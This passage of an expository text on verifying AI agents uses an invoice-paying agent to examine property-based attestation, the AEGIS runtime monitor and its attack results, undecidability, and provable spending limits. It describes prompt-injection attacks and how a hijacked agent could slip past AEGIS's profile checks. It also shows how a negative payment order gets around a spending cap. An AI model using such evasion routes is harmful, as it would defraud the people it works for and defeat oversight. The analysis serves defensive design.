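Also in 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, proposed leaving the evaluation to a third party. They were mainly concerned about discrimination, because a service that sees exact configurations can't examine them all and will tend to accept a few common ones, excluding alternatives such as Linux. Revealing exact configurations also helps attackers learn which weaknesses a machine is likely to have.

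In their scheme, an evaluator examines a configuration S and certifies that it has a property P:

```
certificate = Sign(evaluator's key, S || P)
```

For the invoice agent, P might be "never pays more than 500 without human approval". The payments service sends P and a nonce to the agent's machine. In the simplest version, an extended TPM checks that the certificate is valid, that it names P, and that S equals the machine's actual measurement. It then signs a statement containing only P and the nonce:

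```
report = Sign(TPM's key, P || nonce)
```

The payments service learns that the agent has the property without learning which scaffold the agent uses. An update that preserves the property needs a new certificate from the evaluator, but the service's policy stays the same.

This version requires new hardware, so Sadeghi and Stüble describe others. Trusted software could translate measurements into properties, or the machine could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its ordinary TPM report matches a hidden certificate. In another version, every configuration with property P gets its own signing key, but all the signatures verify against the same public key, so the service can't tell the configurations apart.

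None of these versions makes it easier to find out whether P is true. Sadeghi and Stüble do not cover how to evaluate properties, and they consider it difficult, if not impossible, to determine in practice which properties a configuration enforces. Release 12 of the invoice agent skipped the limit for invoices in foreign currencies. An evaluator who missed that flaw would have certified P, and the hardware would have signed a false claim that P holds. The evaluator also needs a way to withdraw the certificate once someone finds the flaw, which raises the same problems as withdrawing a reference value.

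Haldar and colleagues' virtual machine can check the program while it runs, so it can react to events that nobody predicted, but only by applying rules that someone wrote beforehand. Sadeghi and Stüble's evaluator checks the program once, in advance, and can use judgement and consider the software's purpose.

### AEGIS

The system in *Attestation is All You Need*, called AEGIS, applies runtime checking to AI agents on shared supercomputers. Each agent gets a profile of permitted behaviour based on its job. A profile for the invoice agent might look like this:

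```
read:     /invoices
connect:  model server, payments service
tools:    read_invoice, send_payment
send:     at most 200 KB an hour
```

Users can write the profile themselves, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from a description of the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, the software that assigns jobs to machines, so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive profile.

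The checks then run in a cycle:

1. Probes in the operating system's kernel record when the agent opens files, reads or writes data, connects to a network address, sends data or starts a program.
2. Every second, a collector on the machine signs a bundle of these records and sends it to a central verifier.
3. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile. It also compares agents with each other, and raises an alert if one agent writes to a file that another reads soon afterwards.
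4. AEGIS responds according to the severity of any violation. It can slow the agent down, withdraw its access to files, suspend its job, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

#### Results

The designers staged four kinds of attack on one server, three times each. AEGIS detected all twelve, about half a second after each attack began:

| Attack | Detected | Data sent before detection (median) |
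|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in shared files | 3 of 3 | 68 bytes |
| Instructions left in a shared temporary directory | 3 of 3 | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool | 3 of 3 | 519 bytes |
| Two agents passing data between them | 3 of 3 | 503 bytes |

With reports every second, detection took half a second because each attack in the test began midway between two reports. With reports every ten seconds, it took five seconds. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time at the one-second setting. In the worst case, the kernel probes added 28% to the running time of a program that only read files.

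On recorded versions of the same four attacks, three simpler defences (monitoring for data leaks, auditing file access and a strict sandbox) each detected two. A fourth defence, which looked for unusual behaviour in each agent separately, detected none. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six ordinary workflows with 42 actions in total. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the actions were independent and typical, the result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 7% per action.

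The detection rate also reflects these particular attacks more than attacks in general. In a further experiment, the designers switched off four specialised checks one at a time, and AEGIS missed exactly one attack each time. With only the rules about file paths, it detected none. Each recorded attack therefore had a matching check, and an attacker who knew the checks would try something else. One of the four checks looks for known injection phrases, although the paper presents AEGIS as an alternative to searching for known bad patterns. This check is off by default, and without it AEGIS detected three of the four recorded attacks.

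#### What AEGIS would see of the invoice agent

When the hijacked invoice agent pays the thief, it reads a permitted file, uses a permitted tool and connects to the payments service. The payment order is encrypted and only a few hundred bytes long. The profile above forbids none of this, so AEGIS would presumably classify the behaviour as compliant. The leak through `get_rate` would also pass if the profile permitted that tool and its server, unless the agent sent more data than its allowance.

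*Attestation is All You Need* acknowledges that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile, and recommends human review where the stakes are high. Even when AEGIS recognises a violation, it responds only after the violation has begun. An account number is shorter than 50 bytes, and a payment takes a single request, so a response time of half a second may be too slow.

AEGIS also assumes that the kernel, the collector and the job scheduler are trustworthy. The signature on a bundle shows that the collector produced it, but an outside party such as the payments service would want hardware evidence that the machine runs the approved kernel and collector. Such behavioural evidence supplements code attestation but still depends on it.

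### Why no checker can judge every program

A better checker might seem able to replace all these rules by examining a program and deciding whether it will behave. For programs in general, this is impossible. Suppose someone offers a checker that takes any program and always answers correctly whether that program will ever pay Mallory. Let Q be any program that makes no payments, and write a new program P:

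```
def P():
    Q()
    send_payment(400, mallory)
```

P pays Mallory if and only if Q eventually finishes. The checker's verdict on P would therefore reveal whether Q finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

A version of his argument starts by assuming that a function `finishes(p, x)` always reports correctly whether program p finishes on input x. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program p, runs forever if `finishes(p, p)` is true, and stops at once if it is false. When D receives its own code, it runs forever if the function reports that it finishes, and finishes if the function reports that it doesn't. The function is wrong either way, so it can't exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except trivial ones that all programs have or all lack.

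The theorem rules out a checker that gives the correct result for every program. It is still possible to prove something about one program, or to build a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". A payments service could reject every scaffold that gets this result, though it would also reject some safe ones.

The invoice agent's behaviour is hard to verify mainly because there are far too many possible invoices to test, and nobody knows how to derive the model's responses to all of them from its weights. The theorem matters less here, since a language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, which leaves little doubt that it will finish. The desired behaviour is also hard to state precisely. Whether the company owes a supplier 400 depends on what the supplier delivered, which no analysis of the code can reveal.

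#### Limits that can be verified

A reviewer can still prove that an enforced limit holds, because the proof doesn't have to predict the model. The payment mediator F, for example, refuses any order that would take its running total, `spent`, above 2,000. The argument for the total has three steps:

```
at the start:      spent = 0
after approval:    new spent = spent + amount <= 2000
after a refusal:   new spent = spent <= 2000
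```

The total starts within the limit and neither outcome can take it above the limit, so it stays within the limit after any number of requests, whatever they contain. The proof relies on F processing one order at a time and on nobody resetting the total.

Writing out the proof also reveals a mistake. The company wants to limit the money paid, but `spent` equals the money paid only if no amount is negative. An agent could request a payment of −500 to a listed supplier. The request would pass all three of F's checks and lower `spent` by 500, so the agent could then pay out 500 more than the limit, and it could do this repeatedly. The payments service would probably reject the negative order, but F would already have changed its total. A fourth check, `amount > 0`, fixes this. Tests with ordinary invoices might never have found the mistake, and F's measurement would have matched throughout.

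Rules of this kind are verifiable because F can check, before each action, whether the action would break the rule. F can't enforce a rule such as "pay only for work that was done" without reliable evidence about the work, for example a delivery record signed by the warehouse.

### The case for identity evidence

Defenders of attestation can accept all of this and reply that identity is meant to rule out substitution, not to prove good behaviour. It lets a verifier apply whatever people have learned about a program to the copy asking for access. Sadeghi and Stüble's certificates also depend on this, since an evaluation of configuration S is useful only if the machine is running S. Allen and colleagues see a similar use for published hashes of open-weight models, which let users confirm that they have the authentic, unmodified model.

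Suppose an independent laboratory gives the invoice agent 300 randomly chosen invoices with planted instructions, and the agent never pays the wrong account. By the same calculation as for replayed answers, the agent fails on at most about 1% of such invoices, with 95% confidence. The payments service can apply this result to the program at the other end of the connection if that program's attested measurement matches the tested agent's. Without attestation, the program could be a different one that redirects every payment.

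This is a strong reply, but the laboratory's result applies to the company only if both use the same model, configuration and tools, and the company's invoices resemble those in the test. A hosted service makes it hard to confirm that the model is the same. An attacker's invoice may not resemble the test invoices, because the attacker can refine it on a private copy of a public scaffold, as a dishonest developer can with a public guardrail. The attacker can then send it to every company whose agent has the same measurement. Once someone reports the attack, though, the verifier can use that measurement to identify the affected agents and withdraw their access.
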